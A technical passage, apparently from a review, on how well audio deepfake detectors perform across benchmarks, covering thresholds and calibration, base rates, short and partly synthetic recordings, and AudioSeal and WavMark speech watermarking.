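Sharma and Wang processed only the synthetic clips, which limits what this table can show. If a detector gives every noisy recording a low score, real or fake, then adding noise only to the fakes lowers its EER without making it any better at recognising synthetic speech. This may explain why RawNet2's EER fell from 51.3% to 27.9% with white noise. AASIST2's EER rose, so noise apparently made it score the fakes as more genuine. Neither result is much evidence of how the detectors would perform on ordinary calls, where real speech is noisy too.

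The table is more useful for judging what an attacker could gain by processing a fake before posting it. Converting the fakes to MP3, which anyone can do with free software, raised the EER of AST-ASVspoof5, the best detector, from 26.7% to 48.4%. Small differences in the table probably don't mean much, since the control, which should change almost nothing, moved one EER by 1.6 points.

The Russian benchmark *RuASD* avoids the problem by degrading both real and synthetic speech. Its synthetic speech comes from 37 TTS systems that can speak Russian, ranging from ElevenLabs and versions of F5-TTS to old offline synthesisers. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tested nine public detectors on this dataset. The table shows the EER for four of them, with about 3,000 clips in each degraded condition.

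| Detector | Clean | MP3 | Noise | Reverberation | Noise and reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 14.3% | 18.7% | 29.2% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Wav2vec 2.0 detector | 22.8% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| AASIST3 | 23.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% | 35.1% | 50.3% |
| Res2TCNGuard | 37.3% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 32.4% |

TCM-ADD, which also has a self-supervised front end, was the best of the nine detectors on clean speech but no better than chance on speech with both noise and reverberation. Res2TCNGuard, a small network that ranked last on clean speech, had the lowest EER on the noisy, reverberant speech. A detector's rank on clean clips is therefore a poor guide to choosing one for recordings from real rooms.

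#### Results for individual generators

An average over many generators can hide large differences between them. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 against six TTS systems and nine vocoders, one at a time. The real speech was always the same 8.56 hours of audiobook recordings, so differences between generators cannot come from the real clips. Five of the TTS systems gave these results:

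| Generator | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | XLSR-SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 14.24% | 41.22% | 2.58% |
| Grad-TTS | 37.69% | 3.42% | 44.34% |
| YourTTS | 42.67% | 28.57% | 5.46% |
| Matcha-TTS | 41.70% | 35.85% | 48.36% |
| MaskGCT | 56.90% | 45.19% | 24.94% |

SSL-AASIST and XLSR-SLS both use the XLS-R front end, but XLSR-SLS also learns how much weight to give each XLS-R layer. One detected Grad-TTS well but FastSpeech 2 poorly, and the other did the opposite. Mao and colleagues paired both generators with the HiFi-GAN vocoder, so a shared type of vocoder was not enough for either detector to detect both well.

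SSL-AASIST is larger than plain AASIST but did not always do better. On FastSpeech 2, its error rate was about three times as high. The best of the eight detectors had an EER of 24.94% on MaskGCT, which generates codec tokens.

In the vocoder tests, Mao and colleagues converted real recordings to spectrograms and back to audio, and labeled the results as fake. XLSR-SLS had an EER of 0.57% on MelGAN, an early neural vocoder, but 17.49% on the newer Vocos. On BigVGAN, the vocoder with the highest sound quality in the study, the lowest EER was 25.92%. These results fit the concern that detectors rely on flaws in synthetic audio that developers are gradually removing.

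The absolute figures call for some caution because the AASIST in this study had an EER of 26.75% on the 2021 deepfake track, while the released checkpoint has 17.04% in the Arena. Presumably the weights or the selection of clips differed. This discrepancy is too small to explain all the differences between generators.

Singh and colleagues tested SSL-AASIST on three other TTS systems, using 4,000 lines of everyday dialogue for each. Dia2 can start speaking before it has the whole sentence. Maya1 is a language model that predicts codec tokens and can add laughter or whispering. MeloTTS builds on VITS, a design from 2021. The third column below shows the share of real speech SSL-AASIST would flag if its threshold were set to let only 1% of the fakes pass.

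| Generator | SSL-AASIST, EER | SSL-AASIST, real speech flagged at 1% misses | XLS-R-SLS, EER | Whisper-based detector, EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dia2 | 9.18% | 17.05% | 7.07% | 27.20% |
| Maya1 | 19.57% | 73.62% | 17.60% | 35.95% |
| MeloTTS | 23.25% | 50.42% | 27.10% | 17.05% |

These error rates are well below chance, though Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned SSL-AASIST on a training set they don't describe, which may have helped. MeloTTS was harder for SSL-AASIST to detect than the two larger and newer systems, so a generator's age doesn't reliably predict how easy it is to detect. MeloTTS was also the hardest generator for Liu and Liu's small classifier.

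All six authors work for UncovAI, and they report that the company's own detector did far better than the others. They give its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and range from 0.985 to 0.999, but not its EER. Because the company has an interest in its competitors looking weak, an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Training on newer and more varied speech

Most of these detectors had learned from a few old generators, so their failures don't show that detection is impossible. AUDETER is a direct test of what better training data can do. It contains 4,682 hours of synthetic speech from 11 TTS systems and 10 vocoders, including CosyVoice, F5-TTS, Spark-TTS and Zonos. Each TTS system speaks the same words as the real clips, so a detector can't use differences in the text.

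Wang and colleagues retrained SSL-AASIST and XLS-R-SLS on parts of this data and tested them on In-the-Wild. The real speech they trained on came from the Common Voice and People's Speech collections.

| Training data | SSL-AASIST, EER | XLS-R-SLS, EER |
|---|---|---|
| Original versions, not trained on AUDETER | 10.46% | 7.46% |
| All generators, real speech from Common Voice only | 23.71% | 12.13% |
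| TTS systems only, both collections | 11.39% | 11.59% |
| Vocoders only, both collections | 6.18% | 6.09% |
| Five TTS systems and five vocoders, both collections | 5.52% | 5.18% |
| All generators, both collections | 5.05% | 4.17% |

Leaving about half of the generators out of the training data raised the EER by no more than about one percentage point, but leaving out one of the two collections of real speech more than quadrupled SSL-AASIST's EER. Developers who want a detector to work on new generators may therefore gain as much from collecting more real speech as from collecting more fakes. Network size also mattered, since RawNet2 still had an EER of 27.13% after training on all the data.

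The 4.17% is far lower than the released AASIST's 43.02%, but it is the best result rather than an average over repeated runs. It is also weak evidence about unseen generators, because AUDETER and In-the-Wild may share some. Wang and colleagues kept all In-the-Wild recordings out of the training data, but nobody has documented which systems made the fakes in In-the-Wild, and AUDETER includes several that existed by 2022, such as VITS, HiFi-GAN and MelGAN.

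SSL-AASIST and XLS-R-SLS were also retrained on fakes from five TTS systems and five vocoders, then tested on the remaining generators, with real speech from a third collection. Average EER on the unseen generators fell from 29.2% to 2.1% for SSL-AASIST and from 22.0% to 1.8% for XLS-R-SLS. This is the strongest published evidence here that a detector can learn something that carries over to new generators. The main reservation is that one team made all the fakes with the same scripts and procedures, so the unseen clips may have resembled the training clips in ways that an attacker's would not.

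#### Spectra-AASIST

Another detector with AASIST's graph layers, lab260's *Spectra-AASIST*, uses the XLS-R front end and does even better on some of the tests that the original failed. The table compares its Arena results with those on the model pages of two older related detectors, *W2V2-AASIST* (the Arena's version of SSL-AASIST) and *AASIST3*.

| Test set | AASIST3 | W2V2-AASIST | Spectra-AASIST |
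|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 logical access | 9.44% | 0.22% | 0.38% |
| In-the-Wild | 29.72% | 11.22% | 1.46% |
| CD-ADD | 30.73% | 38.57% | 0.03% |
| SONAR | 23.24% | 46.12% | 0.48% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 34.59% | 16.25% | 14.22% |

W2V2-AASIST and Spectra-AASIST have nearly the same design, so the difference in their results on SONAR (46.12% against 0.48%) must come mainly from training. The graph layers evidently didn't cause the older detector's poor result.

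However, the model page does not list the training data and there is no paper, so nobody outside lab260 can check whether Spectra-AASIST was trained on speech from the generators in SONAR and CD-ADD, or even on some of the same recordings. lab260 also runs the Arena, though it lists the detector there without a rank.

The result on ASVspoof 5 is a reason to suspect some overlap. If the new training had taught the detector to recognise synthetic speech in general, it should have helped there too, but the EER was only two percentage points lower than that of W2V2-AASIST. The small improvement could also be because ASVspoof 5 includes attacks designed to fool detectors, and training on a wider range of ordinary generators may do little to prepare a detector for them. Either way, with an EER of 0.03% on one dataset and 14.22% on another, it is hard to predict how the detector would do on a third.

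### Commercial detectors

The best results of all come from companies. According to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, 13 of the 28 systems in its October 2026 release had an accuracy above 95%. Only two of eight had reached that level in May. The test contains 2,262 real and 2,262 synthetic clips in English, in six file formats, and each detector has to use its default threshold. Selvarajan and colleagues list these results, among others:

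| System | Who ran it | Accuracy | Real clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | Vendor | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| deetech.ai | Vendor | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | Podonos | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | Vendor | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | Podonos | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Podonos | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |
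| NII AntiDeepfake (open) | Podonos | 70.47% | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AST trained on ASVspoof 5 (open) | Podonos | 56.83% | 69.0% | 17.4% |
| AASIST (open) | Podonos | 48.17% | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| AASIST3 (open) | Podonos | 47.63% | 6.3% | 98.4% |

If these figures are right, current detectors can catch nearly all speech from popular generators under good conditions. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* attributes the open detectors' weakness to training on ASVspoof 2019, whose attacks predate ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox. The AUDETER results support this explanation, because retraining the same networks cut their errors sharply. Detectors with public weights can still perform well, as Pella Research's pellav2 did with an accuracy of 95.82%.

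The vendors' results still need independent confirmation. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. Of the 13 systems above 95%, Podonos ran only one itself, Resemble DETECT-3B Omni, through Resemble's online service. The other vendors downloaded the clips, ran their own detectors and sent in the answers. Podonos keeps the correct labels secret, which prevents simple copying, but it can't verify that the answers came from the product customers buy. Vendors also see their result before they decide whether to publish it, so the list may leave out some poor results.

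The fake speech in the test probably overlaps with the detectors' training data, and the real speech may too. Podonos doesn't publish its list of generators, so that nobody can tune a detector to it, but this also means nobody can check which ones a vendor had already used. At least one vendor had privileged access to a generator in the test, because Resemble AI makes both a detector and Chatterbox. Training a detector on generators its makers have access to is sensible, but testing it on those generators doesn't show how well it would handle one they had never seen.

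The real clips come from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, three widely used public speech collections. A detector may have been trained on these recordings as examples of real speech, in which case its false alarm rate would be lower on the benchmark than on a stranger's phone call. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate telephone lines, but has not yet published results for them.

The weaker systems' errors also show how much the threshold matters. AASIST3 missed 98.4% of the fakes at its default setting, but its EERs in the Arena show that its scores partly separate real from fake speech, so a better threshold could probably have raised its accuracy. The AST model trained on ASVspoof 5 made the opposite error, flagging 69% of the real clips as fake. A detector matching that description performed best in VoxENES 2026, where Sharma and Wang set the threshold after the test.

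#### A contest with undisclosed generators

ImageCLEF 2026, an academic contest, tested detectors on fakes that competing teams made with TTS systems they did not disclose in advance. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes one entry. It combines features from four pretrained networks, two of them built for speaker recognition, with a linear classifier trained on each. The team trained the classifiers on only 480 real clips and 2,400 fakes that it generated itself.

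The detector caught every fake made by the participants. The research team had used popular systems such as F5-TTS, XTTS v2 and CosyVoice 3 to generate its own fakes, so other teams may well have chosen some of the same ones.

It also flagged 11.25% of the real recordings that the organisers held back. Kim and colleagues call these false alarms the main open problem for practical use. They set the cut-off by ranking all the clips in the test set, which someone with a single suspicious recording can't do.

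## What a detector's score means for an unknown recording

A journalist with one suspicious clip, or a bank with one caller, has to compare the detector's score with a threshold chosen beforehand. The detector's equal error rate (EER) is a poor guide to how well that will work, because it is measured at a threshold set using the labels of the test clips. Even at a well-chosen threshold, most of the recordings a detector flags as fake can be real if fakes are rare.

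### Choosing the threshold in advance

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They took the released SSL-AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019, and set its threshold where the two error rates were equal on the 2019 evaluation data. They then applied the same threshold to two other datasets.

| Test set | EER | Real clips flagged at the 2019 threshold | Fakes missed at the 2019 threshold |
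|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 (sample) | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| ASVspoof 2021 deepfake (sample) | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |

On In-the-Wild, the detector flagged about 15,700 of the 19,963 real clips as fake and missed only about 35 of the 11,816 fakes. The false alarms were so frequent because most of the real speech in that collection scores below the 2019 threshold. The EER of 11.18% suggests that the detector would be mediocre but usable with a threshold suited to In-the-Wild. Finding such a threshold requires labelled clips of the same kind, which a user often doesn't have.

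Zhou and Wang also tested seven corrections that need no labels, and none was safe on both In-the-Wild and the 2021 sample. The one that did best on In-the-Wild treats the highest-scoring quarter of the new clips as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then puts the threshold between them. It cut the false alarm rate from 78.7% to 47.3%, while misses rose to 1.5%. On the 2021 sample, the same correction accepted every fake as real. Fakes made up 96% of that sample, so even the highest-scoring quarter was mostly fake. The correction works only if the user knows roughly how common fakes are.

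An EER can't reveal this kind of failure or a partial fix for it. Zhou and Wang prove that any adjustment to the scores that keeps the clips in the same order leaves the EER unchanged. For example, if a developer adds 3 to every score, raising the threshold by 3 divides the clips exactly as before. But if a user keeps the old threshold, the same adjustment could reverse thousands of decisions.

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader comparison, with a leaderboard of 12 open-source and 3 commercial detectors tested on 14 datasets. It reports two summary figures for each detector. The average EER allows a separate threshold for every dataset, while the pooled EER uses one threshold for all the clips together.

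| Detector | Average EER | Pooled EER |
|---|---|---|
| Whispeak (commercial) | 3.05% | 3.00% |
| Syntra (commercial) | 5.76% | 11.29% |
| Resemble AI (commercial) | 10.69% | 12.37% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 13.84% | 15.68% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 14.21% | 20.12% |
| SSL-AASIST | 18.02% | 19.47% |
| HuBERT-ECAPA | 33.19% | 43.03% |
| AASIST | 34.49% | 33.16% |

Syntra's error rate nearly doubled when one threshold was used for all datasets instead of a separate one for each. XLSR-Mamba had the second-lowest average EER of the open-source detectors but the fifth-lowest pooled EER. Whispeak's error rate did not rise, which suggests that its scores mean much the same thing on every dataset, although its makers may have trained it on speech like that in the tests.

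The gap between the columns reflects both the threshold and how the datasets are weighted. Pooling counts every clip equally, so large datasets dominate, while the average counts every dataset equally. This may be why AASIST's pooled EER is slightly lower than its average. The pooled threshold also comes from the test clips' labels, so a user with a new recording should expect to do worse.

### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

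The ASVspoof organisers dropped the EER as their main measure for the 2024 challenge, because real users have to set thresholds in advance and because the two kinds of error aren't equally important. Wang and colleagues used a cost instead:

- cost = 1.90 × false alarm rate + miss rate

The organisers had already assumed in 2021 that 5% of recordings are fake and that passing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real recording. Real recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, and dividing 19 by 10 gives the factor of 1.90. A program that passed everything would miss every fake and raise no false alarms, so its detection cost would be exactly 1.

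In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published the full analysis of the 53 teams' entries. Teams in the "closed" condition could train only on the ASVspoof 5 training data, while those in the "open" condition could also use other data and pretrained models such as wav2vec 2.0. Each detector has a minimum cost, measured at the best threshold one could choose knowing the labels, and an actual cost, measured at a threshold fixed beforehand.

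| Detector | Condition | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (organisers' baseline) | Closed | 29.12% | 0.711 | 0.930 |
| AASIST with laundering augmentation | Closed | 25.32% | 0.662 | 0.931 |
| Team T24 | Closed | 10.43% | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Team T32 | Closed | 8.61% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| Team T27 | Open | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |
| Team T45 | Open | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |

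The organisers had retrained AASIST on the ASVspoof 5 training set, so its 29.12% error rate isn't due to old training data. The best open entry, which combined six detectors and used a self-supervised front end, had less than a tenth of that error rate. But at the preset threshold, that entry did no better than a program that accepts every recording as genuine.

The second row comes from *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection*, which took a tenth of the training clips and made nine altered copies of each, for example with echo, street noise or MP3 compression. Adding these copies to the training data brought AASIST's EER almost four percentage points below the baseline's, but the actual cost stayed the same.

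### Calibration

T45 failed at the preset threshold because its scores were on the wrong scale. In a *calibrated* detector, the size of a score has a fixed meaning, usually a log-likelihood ratio:

- s = ln(how often real clips get this score ÷ how often fakes get it)

A calibrated score of 0 is equally common among real and fake clips. Real clips get a score of 2.3 ten times as often as fakes do, and fakes get a score of −4.6 a hundred times as often as real clips do. Someone with calibrated scores can calculate the threshold without any test clips, using how serious each kind of error is and the share of recordings that are fake. Under the ASVspoof 5 assumptions, the threshold is −ln 1.90, or −0.64.

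T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every one of them was above −0.64 and all 542,086 fakes in the evaluation set passed. Wang and colleagues point out that the scores look like probabilities, which are easy to convert:

- s = ln(y ÷ (1 − y))

A clip with y = 0.2 then gets a score of −1.39, and the detector flags it. The conversion keeps the clips in the same order, so the EER is still 2.59%, but it greatly reduced the cost of T45's decisions over a wide range of thresholds. T27's team had calibrated its scores with logistic regression before submitting them. In the simplest case, this method learns from labelled clips how much to scale and shift the scores.

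The organisers also measured how misleading the scores would be to someone who took them as log-likelihood ratios:

- Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) over real clips + average of log₂(1 + eˢ) over fakes)

A detector that gives every clip a score of 0 has a Cllr of 1, so one with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no detector for this purpose. In the first average, a real clip with a score of 0 counts as 1, while one with a score of −10 counts as more than 14. T27 had a Cllr of 0.19 and T45 had 0.79. The AASIST baseline had 4.00, which points to many confident errors, so a user should not take a large AASIST score as strong evidence.

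Calibration is easy, but it holds only for recordings like those used to set it, and it can't fix a detector that ranks clips in the wrong order. A detector that does well on one dataset, even a newer and harder one, may do poorly on another. After the challenge, Wang and colleagues asked the top five open teams to run their detectors on other datasets, and four agreed. On samples of 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips, these detectors had EERs of 3.30% to 4.33% on ASVspoof 5, but 16.27% to 26.63% on ASVspoof 2019 and 6.85% to 14.71% on In-the-Wild. AASIST, by contrast, has a far lower EER on ASVspoof 2019 than on ASVspoof 5.

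### Compressed, short and partly synthetic recordings

An unknown recording is often worse in quality than a test clip. In ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues found that the neural codec Encodec made detection hardest, followed by conventional codecs at telephone bandwidth. Among the better half of the open entries, the median minimum detection cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with the conventional codecs.

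The AASIST with laundering augmentation did even worse with telephone codecs. Its EER was 16.9% on uncompressed clips, 18.0% with MP3, 27.1% with Encodec and 28.8% to 32.5% with the three telephone-bandwidth codecs. MP3 probably did little harm because the training clips included MP3 copies. The training data also included clips resampled to telephone bandwidth, but these evidently weren't enough to prepare the detector for telephone codecs. A bank that checks callers would have to work with such telephone audio.

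Echo is another common problem. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated echo to LibriSeVoc, a dataset of vocoded speech, the EER of XLS-R-SLS rose from 1.96% to 21.39%.

Very short recordings give a detector less evidence. In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a phone could warn its owner as soon as a scammer says "Hi". They trained several detectors on 1.8 million clips, including many with compression and gaps from lost data, and tested them under one clean condition and five increasingly degraded ones. The table shows the average EER for AASIST and for their own detector, designed for short clips.

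| Clip length | AASIST | Detector for short clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 5.88% | 3.44% |
| 1 second | 4.73% | 1.50% |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.10% | 0.75% |
| 2 seconds | 0.99% | 0.36% |

AASIST's EER fell by five-sixths when it was given two seconds of audio instead of half a second. EERs would probably be higher on real calls, because the researchers prepared the training data specifically for this kind of degradation. Detectors in other studies did worse on short clips. The best version in *Fake-Mamba* (2025) had an EER of 9.44% on clips under three seconds. The small detector in *RawTFNet* (2025) had an EER above 10% on clips under two seconds and about 5% on clips of two to four seconds, the length it was trained on.

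Long recordings pose a different problem, because a forger may replace only a few words. AASIST examines about four seconds at a time, so a user would have to split a ten-minute speech into 150 windows and check each one. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.83% per window and errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a genuine speech is then 1 − 0.9917¹⁵⁰, or 71%. Windows from one speech share a voice and a microphone, so their errors won't be independent, and the true chance is probably lower. Still, a threshold that suits single clips would flag too many genuine long recordings.

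*Localisers* are detectors built for partial fakes. They score short stretches of a recording, often 160 milliseconds each, to indicate which words somebody has replaced. They can work well on data similar to their training data. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports an EER of 6.55% over all the stretches in PartialSpoof, an older dataset of partial fakes. But *SPADE* (Tseng, Fursule and colleagues, 2026) tested another localiser trained on PartialSpoof and reports an average EER of 46.12%, close to chance, on SPADE's own English recordings.

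SPADE contains partly synthetic speech in 12 languages. Tseng and colleagues either had a language model reword real transcripts or picked spans to regenerate, then produced the new speech with up to five generators per language. They trained one localiser on all five English generators and five more, each with one generator left out.

| Generator in the test | EER, trained on all five | EER, trained on the other four |
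|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 4.62% | 37.73% |
| SSR-Speech | 14.94% | 20.03% |
| VoiceCraft | 17.05% | 22.33% |
| VoiceCraft-X | 1.16% | 18.58% |
| XTTS v2 | 0.78% | 14.65% |

A localiser trained on four generators did not work well on a fifth. This is less encouraging than AUDETER's result, where training on ten generators worked well for unseen ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because AUDETER's fakes are entirely synthetic and its training set is far larger, but they do suggest that partial fakes are harder.

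An unfamiliar language raised error rates less than an unfamiliar generator did. A localiser trained only on English fakes from XTTS v2 had an average EER of 2.25% across the 12 languages, though its EER on Chinese was 14.81%. Noise had a larger effect. Background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB raised the same localiser's EER on English from 0.31% to 10.37%, and raised the EER of one trained and tested on VoiceCraft-X from 0.65% to 27.91%.

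Attackers can also alter fakes to get them past detectors, and the detectors entered in ASVspoof 5 generally did worse on such fakes than on ordinary ones.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that a user has somehow found a good threshold and knows both error rates. The chance that a flagged clip is really fake still depends on the base rate. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the standard formula, which applies to speech as well as to images:

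- share of flags that are right = caught fakes ÷ (caught fakes + flagged real clips)
- caught fakes = base rate × (1 − miss rate)
- flagged real clips = (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

This example uses a hypothetical social network that checks 1,000,000 clips, of which 1,000 are fake, a base rate of 0.1%. The table compares two detectors, each with a miss rate equal to its false alarm rate. One has AASIST's EER of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019, and the other has 28.98%, the lowest EER that Sharma and Wang found on newer generators.

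| | Error rates of 0.83% | Error rates of 28.98% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 992 | 710 |
| Fakes missed | 8 | 290 |
| Real clips flagged | 8,292 | 289,510 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 0.24% |

Even with AASIST's best benchmark result, eight out of nine flagged clips would be real. With the more realistic error rate, the detector would flag about 400 real clips for every fake it caught. In either case, it would be unsafe to delete clips or label them as fake without human review.

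The result is very different where fakes are more common. A bank's telephone line might receive 10,000 calls, of which 500 use synthetic speech. The ASVspoof 5 cost function assumes this 5% share, which is probably too high for most banks. At error rates of 0.83%, the detector catches 496 fakes and flags 79 genuine callers, so 86% of the flagged calls are fake. At error rates of 28.98%, it catches 355 fakes and flags 2,753 genuine callers, so only 11% of the flagged calls are fake.

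A newsroom may see an even higher share of fakes, because its reporters mostly check clips that already look suspicious. If 30 out of 100 such clips are fake, the better detector catches nearly all of them and usually flags at most one real clip. The weaker one flags about 21 of the fakes and about 20 of the 70 real clips.

| Assumed base rate | Flags right at 0.83% | Flags right at 2.59% | Flags right at 28.98% |
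|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (social network) | 11% | 3.6% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 55% | 28% | 2.4% |
| 5% (bank line) | 86% | 66% | 11% |
| 30% (newsroom) | 98% | 94% | 51% |

The middle column uses the EER of the best ASVspoof 5 entry. When the two error rates are equal, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is higher than the error rate. For a social network where one clip in a thousand is fake, the error rate would have to be below 0.1%.

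The two error rates don't have to be equal, and where fakes are rare it is usually better to accept more misses to get fewer false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks. If attacks make up 0.1% of interactions and the defence wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, 8.3% of its interventions are justified. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 47.4% without changing how many attacks are stopped. Catching every attack while leaving the false alarm rate at 1% would raise the share only to about 9%.

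A published EER doesn't show whether a detector can reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or how many fakes it would then miss. Measuring such a low rate takes many real recordings, since 1,000 of them would produce only about one false alarm.

### When a score is still useful

A flag that is probably wrong can still be useful if following it up takes little effort. On the social network, the better detector flags 9,284 of the 1,000,000 clips, including 992 of the 1,000 fakes. About one in nine clips that reviewers check would be fake, instead of one in a thousand. With the weaker detector, they would have to review 290,220 clips and would still miss 290 fakes.

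After an alarm, the bank might phone the customer back on a known number before making a large transfer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests that more false alarms may be acceptable when they lead to callbacks than when they block routine calls. It also recommends checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. Seventy-nine unnecessary callbacks in 10,000 calls seem tolerable if they help stop 496 frauds. At error rates of 28.98%, the bank would unnecessarily call back more than a quarter of its genuine customers.

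A bank also has an advantage over most other users, because it can collect thousands of calls that it knows are genuine. It can run the detector on these calls and set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of them. This avoids the worst failure that Zhou and Wang found, although it doesn't measure how many fakes will get through.

A journalist usually has to combine the score with other evidence, and here calibration is useful. The odds that a clip is fake, after seeing the score, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose that a calibrated detector gives a clip a score of −4.6, which fakes get a hundred times as often as real clips:

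| Chance of a fake before the score | Chance after a score of −4.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 30% | 98% |

The same score justifies a closer look at a random clip from a social network, but is close to decisive for a clip a reporter already had good reason to doubt. A flag from a detector with error rates of 28.98% multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by only about 2.5. If that detector passes the clip, a 30% probability that it is synthetic falls to 15%, which is still far too high to publish the clip as genuine.

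A second detector's score justifies multiplying the odds again only if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Two detectors trained on the same ASVspoof recordings may well misjudge the same clip for the same reason. A call to the supposed speaker, or an original recording from someone else who was in the room, adds more evidence because neither depends on how the clip sounds.

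## What a watermark adds and what it cannot do

Watermarks can identify synthetic recordings even if the speech has no flaws, but only if the maker added them. Watermarks can also make detectors worse if their developers aren't careful about training data.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, introduced AudioSeal, a system from Meta with two neural networks. The first, the embedder, takes finished speech and computes a second, very faint waveform of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked speech:

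- marked speech = s + δ, where s is the original waveform and δ is the watermark

The second network, the decoder, estimates the probability that each sample of a recording (16,000 a second) carries the mark. By default, it reports a mark if the average probability over the whole clip is above 0.5.

The two networks learn together, because the decoder needs marks to find and the embedder needs to know whether its marks can be found. A training step goes like this:

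1. The embedder marks one second of speech.
2. The training program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. For each one, it restores the original speech with a probability of 40%, inserts silence (20%), inserts other audio (20%) or changes nothing (20%).
3. It alters the sound, for example with noise or an echo, and picks the alterations that the decoder finds hardest more often.
4. The decoder scores every sample, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce the errors.

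The second step trains the decoder to detect where a mark starts and stops, which is useful for recordings that are only partly synthetic. When one second of a ten-second clip was marked, the samples AudioSeal flagged matched the marked ones almost perfectly.

The program measures the decoder's errors with this loss, where p is the probability that the decoder gives to a sample:

- detection loss = average of −ln p over marked samples and −ln(1 − p) over unmarked ones

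A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the sample carries a mark and 2.30 if it doesn't, so confident false alarms are expensive. On its own, this loss would favour a loud mark, which is easy to find. Other losses keep the mark quiet. One of them compares its loudness with that of the speech in each frequency band and short stretch of time:

- l = loudness of the mark − loudness of the speech
- loudness loss = sum of softmax(l) × l

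People can't hear a faint sound under a much louder one at the same pitch and time, so the watermark can be stronger where the speech is loud. If the watermark is 30 decibels quieter than the speech in one place and 5 decibels quieter in another, the softmax used in training puts nearly all the weight on the second place. Training therefore lowers the watermark there and barely changes it in the first. In a listening test, watermarked clips scored 77 out of 100 for quality and the originals scored 80, a difference well within the margin of error.

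AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies which version of a model made a clip. Identifying the version is harder than detecting the watermark. San Roman and colleagues identified the right version out of 10,000 for 56.4% of clips, averaged over a range of edits.

*WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system that hides 32 bits in each second of audio. It uses a single invertible network, in which each layer adds something computed from the message to the audio, and the decoder runs the same layers backwards. The message can start at any point, so the decoder tries again every 0.05 seconds of audio until the first few bits match a fixed pattern. With a ten-bit pattern, an unmarked ten-second clip gives 181 chances of an accidental match. If the bits were random and the attempts independent, 16% of such clips would produce at least one match, so a short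 pattern alone is weak evidence of a watermark. AudioSeal needs no search, and its decoder was 485 times as fast on unmarked audio, which makes up most of what a social network has to check.

### What a mark proves and what its absence doesn't

A watermark decoder can identify recordings made by a cooperating system, while a detector estimates whether a recording sounds machine-made. In the Voicebox experiment, Meta's classifier was only 70.4% to 90.7% accurate when the real speech had been through the same vocoder as the fakes. San Roman and colleagues repeated the test with AudioSeal marks in the generated clips and got 100% accuracy, because passing real speech through the vocoder doesn't add a mark. But AudioSeal could not have identified Voicebox clips that nobody had marked.

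Developers of open-weight generators can add a watermark by default, but they can't make users keep it. For *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) ran six open TTS systems with any built-in watermarking turned off because their experiment required unmarked speech. Watermarks can also be lost or removed after a clip is generated. A missing watermark is therefore little evidence that speech is real, unless most fakes carry one.

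The following example uses the newsroom from the previous section, where 30% of suspicious clips are fake, and the two shares of marked fakes given earlier. It assumes that the decoder wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked clips.

| Share of fakes with a readable mark | Chance of a fake if the decoder finds a mark | Chance of a fake if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 15% |
| 5% | 72% | 29% |

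If few fakes carry marks, finding none hardly changes the 30%. The decoder's false alarms also matter more, since real recordings make up 28% of the clips in which it reports a mark. Even a real mark doesn't prove the speech is synthetic, because somebody may have added it to a genuine recording.

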